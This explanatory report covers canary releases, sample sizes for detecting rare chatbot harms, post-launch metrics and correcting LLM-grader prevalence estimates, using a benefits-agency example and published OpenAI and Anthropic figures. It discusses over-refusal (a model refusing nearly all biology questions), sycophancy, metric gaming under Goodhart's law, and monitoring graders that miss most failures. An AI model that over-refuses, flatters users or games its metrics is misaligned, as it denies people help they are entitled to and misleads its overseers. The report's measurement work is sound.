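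Filters also need a gradual rollout, because a filter tuned to one model's phrasing may miss the same content when another model words it differently. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that never alters a filter after release. It runs several versions side by side, so the operator can move customers to a new version gradually and move them back immediately.

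The version under test must also stay the same throughout the canary. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* treats any change as a new candidate, because otherwise the team is no longer measuring the version that passed its tests. It recommends recording an exact identifier for each version, the start and end times, the amount of traffic, the metrics, any alerts and the reason for a rollback. Small releases make all of this easier. If the agency changes the model one week and the payment rates the next, it can reverse the model change without losing the new rates.

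### How many conversations does it take to see a rare harm?

Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, and that conversations are independent, so one going wrong makes the next no more likely to. The chance that a single conversation is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a harm occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, a canary of 10,000 conversations has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one case. For a harm with rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing at least one therefore requires (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which here gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 conversations. In general, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/p conversations.

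*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises releasing a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours. At the benefits agency, that would be between about 2,900 and 11,400 conversations. If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing at least one case would be between 25% and 68%. Such a canary release is long enough to catch a broken prompt, but a clean result is weak evidence that rare harms are absent.

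One case of harm doesn't show that the new version is worse, because the old version may cause the same harm, so the agency has to compare rates. Suppose the old version causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a rate we call p, and the new version causes harm at twice that rate. With n conversations in each group, the agency expects np harms from the old version and 2np from the new, a difference of np. Counts of rare events have a variance about equal to their average, so the difference has a variance of about 3np and a standard deviation of about √(3np).

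The agency then makes two choices. It tests at the 5% level, which means accepting a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions, and this requires a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, which adds another 0.84. So

np / √(3np) = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.

Squaring both sides gives np/3 ≈ 7.85, so np ≈ 23.5. With p at 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 235,000 conversations per group. It would expect about 24 harms in one group and 47 in the other.

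Xia and colleagues give a common shortcut for sample size, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference. With the old version's variance, it yields only 160,000 here because it assumes that both groups have the same variance. When the rate of a rare harm doubles, its variance doubles too.

The last column of this table assumes that the canary and the control group each get 5% of the agency's traffic, or 20,000 conversations a week.

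| Harm rate in the old version | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Conversations per group to detect a doubling | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 | Under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 | 8 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 | 12 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.35 million | Over 2 years |

The figures in the table are too low unless somebody checks every conversation and recognises any harm, and the outcomes are independent. If reviewers read one conversation in ten, n counts only the conversations they read. Outcomes may not be independent, because a resident in temporary accommodation who asks the same question five times may get five wrong answers for the same reason. If each resident holds m conversations whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the agency needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many conversations, which is 1.8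 times as many when m is 5 and ρ is 0.2.

### Setting the size of the next stage

The same arithmetic can set the size of each stage. After n conversations without a harm, the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Suppose it is willing to risk ten wrongly discouraged residents in the next stage, a number someone must still justify to the residents who bear the risk. After 3,000 conversations without a harm, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so the next stage should have at most 10,000 conversations. If those are also free of harm, the limit falls to 3 in 13,000, and the following stage can have about 43,000. Each stage can be a little over three times as large as all the earlier ones together, so it makes sense to multiply the stage size rather than increase it by equal steps.

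Zhao and colleagues use a more formal version. Given the data so far, their rule picks the largest next stage that keeps the probability of total damage exceeding a tolerated amount C below a limit R. They tested it on real Uber data with an artificial fault added. The rule detected the fault after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 hours for a fixed schedule of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Damage exceeded C in 12% of trials under both. The fault affected a very common event, so each day provided plenty of data about it. With rare harms, the rollout would have to move much more slowly. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) also divides a total risk budget among the stages, and contrasts this with the fixed seven-day schedule that Apple offers for app updates.

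### Checking early without raising false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% false alarm rate only if the team looks at the results once, at a time fixed in advance. The team may want to look before the twelve weeks are over, since residents may be losing money, but looking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant difference raises the false alarm rate. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for medical trials. With two equally good treatments, five looks at a 5% test produce a false alarm 14% of the time, ten looks 19% and a hundred looks 37%. Five separate experiments would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The rate for five looks is lower because each look reuses the earlier data.

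The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. For five looks, Pocock sets the significance level at 1.58% instead of 5%, which brings the overall rate of false alarms back to 5%. He applied this to a lymphoma trial in which, by the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference was significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, and he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

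A team can also require very strong evidence to stop at an early look at the data, and close to the usual amount at the last. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* examined these thresholds, called O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, for yes-or-no outcomes like "harmful" and "harmless". Adding one chance to stop halfway raised the maximum sample only slightly, from 500 per group to at most 519.

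Other methods let a team check the results as often as it likes. A simple method for rare harms needs two groups of equal size, one using each version. If the versions are equally safe, each new harm is as likely to come from one as from the other. If the new version is twice as harmful, it will cause two-thirds of the harms. The agency starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 4/3 (two-thirds divided by one-half) each time the new version causes a harm, and by 2/3 (one-third divided by one-half) each time the old version does. When the versions are equally safe, these factors average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agency can therefore check after every harm and reverse the rollout if the score reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

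With a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, a version that doubles the harm would trigger this alarm after an average of roughly 185,000 conversations per group, and a version that multiplies the harm by ten would trigger it after about 13,000. Sequential tests like this one still need many conversations to detect small differences, but they let a team stop a much more harmful version early.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, built a more general test for canaries at Netflix. It compares the full range of results instead of the average, because a new version can make long delays more common without changing the average delay. In one canary, the test took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in the time videos took to start. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some devices from playing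 anything. Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

They also simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and ran a 5% test after every new pair of observations. Two standard tests produced 64 and 57 false alarms, and the sequential test produced none. However, the sequential test is less precise. By their formulas, its margin of error after 10,000 observations is about twice that of a test used once, so it needs about four times the data to be equally precise. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a way to avoid some of this extra data collection by statistically removing variation unrelated to the new version.

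Netflix could act within seconds because its viewers press play constantly. The benefits agency may find one serious harm a week, and no statistical method can make that data arrive faster. Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that their test takes longer when events are rare. They suggest comparing each version's share of the events instead, as the score above does.

Repeat users can also distort sequential tests. Zhao and colleagues found that treating every session as independent raised too many false alarms, and corrected this by measuring how much the results changed when they left out one group of users at a time. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) describes a related error that arises when each user has several observations, the "peeking problem 2.0". Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* notes that some sequential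 tests suit data that arrive in daily batches and others suit real-time data. If the agency's reviewers report once a week, a few planned checks with stricter thresholds are probably enough.

### What a larger canary still misses

Some harms take longer to appear than any canary lasts. If the system wrongly tells a resident that she can't claim, she may lose money for months, and the agency may learn of it only if she appeals. Giving the new version to every resident for two days would not reveal this any sooner. The agency could keep a small random group on the old version after the general release and compare claims and appeals six months later. But if the new version is better, that group will have had worse advice for six months.

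Harms that occur only in long conversations are harder to detect. If a harm can occur only in a share g of conversations, the chance of seeing it falls to 1 − (1 − gp)ⁿ. Suppose the chatbot starts to forget the eligibility rules after fifty messages, and only 1 conversation in 500 gets that far. If 1 in 10,000 of those long conversations ends in harm, the agency needs about 15 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a single case, which is more than eight months of its entire traffic. The agency would do better to test long conversations deliberately. Similarly, a tester who never left a session for an hour could not have triggered Anthropic's idle-session bug.

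A canary also tests a version only under the conditions of that week. The routing fault at Anthropic affected 0.8% of requests to one model when it began on 5 August 2025. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic releases changes to small canary groups first, but its evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

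The formula for long conversations also applies to groups of people. If 2% of residents write in a particular minority language, and the chatbot harms 1 in 10,000 of their conversations, the agency needs 1.5 million conversations in total for a 95% chance of seeing one case. A 5% canary would take about 75 weeks. If a group is absent from the canary, g is zero, and so is the chance of detecting harm to that group, whatever the size of the canary. This can easily happen if the agency runs the canary only on its website and later offers the chatbot by phone to people without internet access. To find out whether the chatbot harms them, the agency has to recruit some of them before it opens the phone line.

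## Which ethical and quality metrics are tracked after launch?

A canary release can compare two versions only on the metrics the team has chosen to measure. To measure wrong answers, for example, the benefits agency has to define a wrong answer, decide who looks for them, and choose whether to calculate the rate per message, conversation or resident. This table gives workable definitions of eleven metrics, though organisations define them differently.

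| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | Source of the data | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Answers that break the safety policy | All answers, or answers to risky requests | Automated labels on a sample, with human checks | Harm that appears only after the conversation |
| Needless refusals | Harmless requests that the system refuses | All harmless requests | Filter logs, labelled samples | People who give up asking |
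| Factual errors | False claims, or answers with at least one | All checkable claims, or all answers | Expert review, user flags | Errors that users believe, and omissions |
| Sycophancy | Answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief or bad plan | Conversations where the user voices one | Labelled samples, tests that vary the user's opinion | Users may rate these answers highly |
| Emotional reliance | Users who show signs of unhealthy attachment | Users active that week | Labelled conversations, surveys | Attachment that users never mention |
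| Privacy leaks | Answers that reveal personal data improperly | Answers that draw on personal data | Output scans, tests with planted records | Details that identify someone only in combination |
| Gaps between groups | One group's harmed users, minus another's, each as a rate | Users in each group | Samples with group data, surveys | Small groups, and people who stay away |
| Complaints | Complaints about the system | Users or conversations | Forms, helplines, advice charities | People who don't know that the answer was wrong |
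| Upheld appeals | Decisions that reviewers reverse | Appeals decided | Appeal records | Wronged people who never appeal |
| Incidents by severity | Incidents at each level of severity | Users, conversations or hours of use | Incident reports, monitoring | Harm spread thinly over many people |
| Time to detection | Total time from onset to detection | Incidents detected | Incident timelines | Incidents that nobody has found |

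The measure in the last row can get worse when a team improves its monitoring. Suppose the agency finds three faults after one, two and three days, an average of two days. It then improves its monitoring and finds a fourth fault that has been present for 90 days. The average rises to 24 days.

Complaints are also hard to interpret. A participant in one of the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some people never report a problem because they don't know they can, or because reporting takes too much effort.

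### What practitioners told NIST

No accepted standard prescribes a list like this one. To find out what organisations monitor and where they struggle, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes, and the team sorted passages from the papers in the same way. The result was six categories of monitoring:

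- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational: whether its infrastructure provides a steady service.
- Human factors: how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of its output.
- Security: where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects help people to flourish.

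For the most part, factual errors fall under functionality, sycophancy and emotional reliance fall under human factors, and gaps between groups fall under large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria, and the term "AI incident" has no clear definition. A company that reports twice as many incidents as another may simply define them more broadly.

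Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. Their study records what practitioners and researchers say, so it can't show which metrics reduce harm.

### Per message or per person

Suppose the agency edits its system prompt so that the chatbot ends every answer with a friendly question. Residents start sending more messages, most of them harmless, while word of the service spreads. These are the figures for one week before the change and one week some months later:

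| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who use the chatbot | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Messages answered | 1 million | 3 million |
| Answers that wrongly discourage a claim | 500 | 900 |
| Residents who receive such an answer | 400 | 750 |
| Rate per message | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Share of residents affected | 0.20% | 0.25% |

The rate per message has fallen by 40%, but the number of people affected has almost doubled. Growth explains only part of this increase, because each resident's risk has risen too. The rate fell because the extra small talk increased the total number of messages.

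The two denominators also give very different figures in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but only 0.03% of messages did. The share of messages is lower because these users also send ordinary messages, such as requests for recipes. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that the first figure represented 1.2 million people. The yearly total could be much higher if different people show these signs each week.

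These figures measure what users revealed about themselves, not how ChatGPT replied. The share could rise because more lonely people signed up, even if every reply was good. A team therefore needs a second metric, the share of those conversations in which the system responded badly.

Factual errors can be measured per claim or per answer, and the two measures can give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. For example, if errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims and a 4% error rate per claim has a 33.5% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of containing an error. With 13 claims and a 3% error rate, the chance is 32.7%, so a reader who relies on the whole answer gains almost nothing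 from the lower error rate per claim.

The reported rates of filtered or refused requests vary most for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that its filters passed requests to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reported two outside measurements. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on about 8% of tasks in a broad index, and Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. All three figures can be right because they cover different kinds of use, but a biologist would have learned little from Anthropic's figure about how often Fable 5 would refuse biology questions.

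### Counts without a denominator

Some published figures have no denominator. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that organisations rarely record exposure, meaning how much people used a system, and that without it a count of failures can't be converted into a rate. For example, Anthropic (2026) stated in its transparency reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It gave no total number of accounts beside that figure, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger share of accounts was being banned or Claude was just gaining users.

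Better detection can also raise a count. Anthropic (2025) reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. The earlier report describes software that matches uploads against known images, and the later one also describes classifiers, which can flag new material. Some of the eightfold rise may come from the classifiers rather than from more abuse.

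The appeals figures are more useful because they have a denominator. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) received 36,000 appeals against bans and reversed 1,500 of the bans, or 4.2%. A year later it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3%. The reversals don't include people who were wrongly banned but didn't appeal. If bans without an appeal were wrong just as often, the total number of wrongful bans for late 2025 would be about 47,000. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but 1,700 is almost certainly too low.

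Counts also treat a small harm and a grave one alike. Pan and colleagues suggest estimating risk as

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose one version of the benefits chatbot delays a payment in 10 of every 10,000 conversations, and the agency gives a delay a severity of 1. Another version causes only 2 harms per 10,000, but each leads to an eviction, with a severity of 10. The second version has a fifth as many incidents and twice the risk (0.002 against 0.001).

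The agency chose those weights, and someone who has been evicted might choose different ones. An average can also hide one catastrophic failure among many trivial ones. It is safer to also publish the number of incidents at each severity level.

### Hard-test scores and real-use rates

Many of the failure rates AI companies publish come from deliberately difficult tests, so they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI builds its main safety tests for GPT-5.5 around cases that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on harassment, meaning it gave an unacceptable answer in about 18% of the harassment cases. OpenAI also estimated the rate in ordinary use. It took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. About 0.056% of replies appeared to break the harassment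 policy, roughly one three-hundredth of the rate on the difficult test.

A hard test produces enough failures to compare two models, while a rate from ordinary use helps show how many people a problem reaches. OpenAI estimated the 0.056% rate before release, without the filters it adds to the product, so it expected the real rate to be lower. It also called the method experimental and warned that its bias is sometimes significant.

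The privacy score a company reports can depend on which test it quotes. OpenAI found that its ChatGPT agent scored 0.988 and 0.996 on two standard tests on personal data, and 0.932 on a harder test based on real conversations.

The emotional reliance figures from October 2025 show how much the measures can differ for one update. On OpenAI's hard test, acceptable answers rose from 50% to 97%, so failures fell by 94%. OpenAI estimated that bad answers in recent real use fell by about 80%. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired answers, but their baseline was an older model, GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed, so part of any difference depends on who judges the answers.

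OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that error rates on its difficult tests are "not representative of average production traffic", and repeats the point for its tests concerning users under 18. It also advises against comparing most scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and test sets change. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the test.

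System cards are better for comparing models than for learning how many people a model harms. Transparency reports describe real use, but they mostly count the company's responses, such as bans and referrals. The data for better figures exists. OpenAI said in July 2026 that monitoring its voice models lets it measure prevalence after launch. Publishing that prevalence regularly, with the same definition each time, would inform the public more than another hard test.

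### Harmful answers against needless refusals

A system that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. To see what lies between that and answering everything, suppose the benefits agency filters out requests for help with fraud. In a week, 200 of 100,000 requests come from people who want to hide income. The other 99,800 are honest, but some sound similar, such as a man asking what happens if he forgot to report a part-time job. The agency can set its filter strictly or leniently, or train a better one:

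| Filter | Fraud requests answered | Honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 (5%) | 3,992 (4%) |
| Lenient | 40 (20%) | 499 (0.5%) |
| Retrained | 10 (5%) | 499 (0.5%) |

Moving from the lenient to the strict setting stops 30 more fraud requests but refuses 3,493 more honest ones, or about 116 for each fraud request stopped. The strict setting is worth using only if answering one fraud request does more than about 116 times as much damage as refusing an honest one. That seems unlikely for advice on hiding a part-time job, but much more plausible for help with a biological weapon.

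Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad biology filters because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, over the following weeks, the company rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In testing, these changes cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

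The retrained filter in the table improves one metric without making the other worse. A more lenient filter would also have reduced Anthropic's refusals, but it would have let more harmful requests through. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmful requests that get through and says only that the new filter still generally catches them. There may be good security reasons for keeping the exact figure private, but without it the public can't tell whether the filter became more accurate or just more lenient.

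Customers also complain when safeguards intervene. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said the interventions were partly why his users wanted to depend less on Claude. Few customers will complain that a filter let a stranger's dangerous request through, so commercial pressure mostly favours leniency, whatever the right balance is.

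Results for newer models are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. Results also depend on whether a company tests the model alone or the whole product. Anthropic reported very low rates of needless refusal for Fable 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, while the filters around the same model were blocking most of biology.

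Other metrics conflict in similar ways. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, note that better memory can make a system more effective but may increase privacy risks. The notes the benefits chatbot keeps on each household, for example, also increase the amount of personal information it could leak.

### When a metric becomes a target

Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle. It holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. For example, if the agency rewarded its team for reducing wrongful discouragement, the team could instruct the chatbot to answer every eligibility question with "You may qualify, so please ask an adviser." This would reduce the metric to zero without answering anyone's question.

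Length has inflated scores on OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades health answers against a list of points that a good answer should include. A longer answer has more chances to include them. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5's 63.1, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which puts GPT-5.1 at 50.9, below GPT-5 at 57.7. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone lengthened the answers to raise the score, but training on the old score would have taught a model to write longer answers.

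A test can also mark good behaviour as bad. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a hate speech test, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the low score to the model translating text that contained hateful material when asked, which its policies allow. Training the model to recover the lost points would have made it worse at translation.

A safety test also stops distinguishing between models once nearly all of them get full marks, so OpenAI has replaced its standard safety tests with harder ones. The new scores are more informative, but they can't be compared directly with the old ones. The agency could run each old test alongside its replacement for a few months, and have people outside the product team review a fresh sample of conversations that nobody has trained on.

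Teams may be especially tempted to optimize for user approval because it is easy to collect. When OpenAI tested a feature that carries warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones, users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between answers with and without it. A team that kept only features that raised its ratings would have had no reason to keep this one.

### Who chooses, and what nobody counts

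The company that runs a system usually chooses the metrics. OpenAI describes a five-step process for sensitive conversations, in which it defines the problem, begins to measure it, checks its definitions with outside experts, reduces the risk and measures again. The experts can improve a definition, but only after OpenAI has chosen the problem.

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until its safety researchers joined a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Together they analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But engagement metrics alone would have missed the problem, because they treat heavy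 use as success. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

Someone eventually took responsibility for that harm, but this may not happen with others. Workshop participants also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. Teams have easy access to chat logs, so they study conversations more than their consequences. Participants observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic cases over small losses spread across thousands of people. They also saw few incentives to report incidents and asked who is responsible for fixing a problem once somebody finds it.

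If the benefits agency's chatbot wrongly turns a woman away, she may fall behind on her rent and ask the city for emergency housing. The model's developer sees a polite exchange, the agency sees one fewer claim to process, and the city sees another homeless family with no sign that a chatbot was involved. To count cases like hers, someone at the agency would have to ask the city and the advice charities every month how many of their new clients had been told they didn't qualify for benefits. That person would also need the authority to stop a rollout based on the answers.

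## How is a rare or sensitive harm measured in real conversations?

Suppose the benefits agency wants to know how many residents show signs of suicidal intent while using its chatbot. A keyword search would miss people who express it indirectly, and staff can't read 400,000 conversations a week, so the agency can have a language model read them. But when a harm is very rare, even an accurate model may flag as many conversations wrongly as correctly, so the agency also has to measure the model's mistakes and correct its count for them.

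### From a definition to a grader

The agency starts with a taxonomy, a written guide to what counts as a case. The guide has to distinguish "I can't live on this", which is usually a complaint about money, from a message by a resident who says she has written goodbye letters to her children and needs help at once. OpenAI's taxonomies also describe good and bad replies. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A harm has to be defined before anyone can count it. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's investigators used to search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but at that time did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

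Several experts then label the same examples separately, so that the agency can see how often they agree. Luck accounts for some of the 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two experts each called half the replies bad at random, they would agree 50% of the time. Relative to that baseline, 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The agency also needs a rule for disputed examples, because counting a case when either expert sees one gives a higher prevalence than counting it only when both do.

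The next step is to build a grader, a model that applies the taxonomy. The agency can put the taxonomy in a language model's prompt or train a smaller model on the experts' labels. It should then test the grader on labelled examples the grader has not seen. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that their automated grader matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases, with a kappa of 0.667.

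The share of people a grader classifies correctly is a poor measure of its quality when the harm is rare. If 0.15% of residents show signs of suicidal intent, a grader that never flags anyone is right about 99.85% of them. The agency needs to measure sensitivity, the share of real cases that the grader flags, separately from specificity, the share of other people it does not flag.

The agency also has to decide what unit the grader judges. Suppose the grader reads one message at a time and wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 10,000. A resident who sends 50 harmless messages then has a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰) of at least one false flag, which is more than three times the true prevalence. To report a share of residents, the agency has to measure the grader's errors per resident.

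### When half the flags are wrong

Suppose 200,000 residents use the chatbot in a week, and 300 of them (0.15%) show signs of suicidal intent. The table compares two graders that both correctly flag 80% of these residents. One wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, and the other wrongly flags 1%.

| | Wrongly flags 0.1% | Wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with signs, flagged | 240 | 240 |
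| Residents with signs, missed | 60 | 60 |
| Other residents, flagged | 200 | 1,997 |
| Share of all residents flagged | 0.22% | 1.12% |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 11% |

The less accurate grader still correctly clears 99% of the people who show no signs, but there are so many such people that nearly nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

OpenAI accepts some false flags because a grader that flagged fewer conversations would miss too many unsafe ones, and it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Accepting false flags is reasonable if a flag only adds a helpline number to the reply, but much harder to defend if it alerts the resident's family.

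False flags also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If the true share of residents fell by half, to 0.075%, the better grader's flagged rate would fall from 0.22% to 0.16%. A manager who looked only at flags would see a drop of 27% instead of 50%.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The flagged rate f combines real cases that the grader catches and false alarms about everyone else. With true prevalence π, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp,

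f = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders. For the better grader, the correction gives (0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.15%, which is the true figure.

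In practice the agency doesn't know the specificity and has to estimate it from examples that experts have labelled. Suppose the experts label 1,000 residents who show no signs. On average the grader will wrongly flag one of them, but chance may make it none or three, and the corrected estimate changes dramatically:

| False flags among the 1,000 | Chance of this result | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
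| 0 | 37% | 0.27% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 3 or more | 8% | Below zero |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible, whenever the flagged rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, but the agency shouldn't treat that zero as evidence that no resident is at risk.

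*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small, which happens when a grader is barely better than chance. With a rare harm, the correction is unstable even for a good grader, because the top of the fraction subtracts a small number from another small number. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the estimate makes this clear:

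Var(π) ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

n is the number of people whose conversations the grader reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled people without and with the harm. When π is tiny, multiplying by π² nearly eliminates the error from sensitivity, but multiplying by (1 − π)² barely reduces the error from specificity. To estimate a rate of 0.15% to within 0.03 percentage points, the agency would need about 67,000 labelled residents without signs, even if the grader read an unlimited number of conversations. About 200 labels are enough in one of Lee and colleagues' examples, but there the grader approves 30% of answers and the interval is almost 10 percentage points wide.

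The agency can use its experts' time better by having them read all the flagged conversations, since only 440 residents are flagged each week. The experts would find 240 real cases, or 0.12% of residents, without having to estimate the specificity. Dividing 0.12% by the sensitivity of 80% accounts for the cases that weren't flagged and gives an estimated rate of 0.15%.

The sensitivity is hard to estimate because it depends on cases that nobody has noticed. The 60 missed residents are about 1 in 3,300 of the 199,560 whom the grader did not flag. By the 3/p rule for rare harms, the experts would have to check about 10,000 unflagged residents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing the grader on known cases takes less work, but these may be more obvious than the ones it misses in real use. If so, the agency would overestimate the sensitivity and report too low a prevalence.

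*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, found that a grader recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns. In one set of conversations, the grader flagged nothing. The study concludes that when sensitivity is this low, a flagged rate near zero provides almost no information about the true rate.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on new conversations as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the proportion of cases in the labelled set differs from that in real traffic, which is useful because experts need to see many more cases than a random sample would contain. But if residents in real conversations express distress less directly than the people in the labelled examples, the sensitivity estimate will be wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026)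 used the same correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, but its labelled set contained only pairs that involved AI reviews. It described the assumption that its grader would do equally well on pairs of human reviews as plausible but untested.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI published its first estimates of mental-health risks among ChatGPT's users on 27 October 2025, along with results for an update to GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, analysing replies or rating them.

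| | Psychosis, mania and related conditions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs (traffic) | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs (traffic) | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies (traffic) | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Acceptable replies before and after the update (hard test) | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
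| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o (clinicians, hard conversations) | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The 0.07% figure represents about 560,000 people, and each 0.15% figure represents 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

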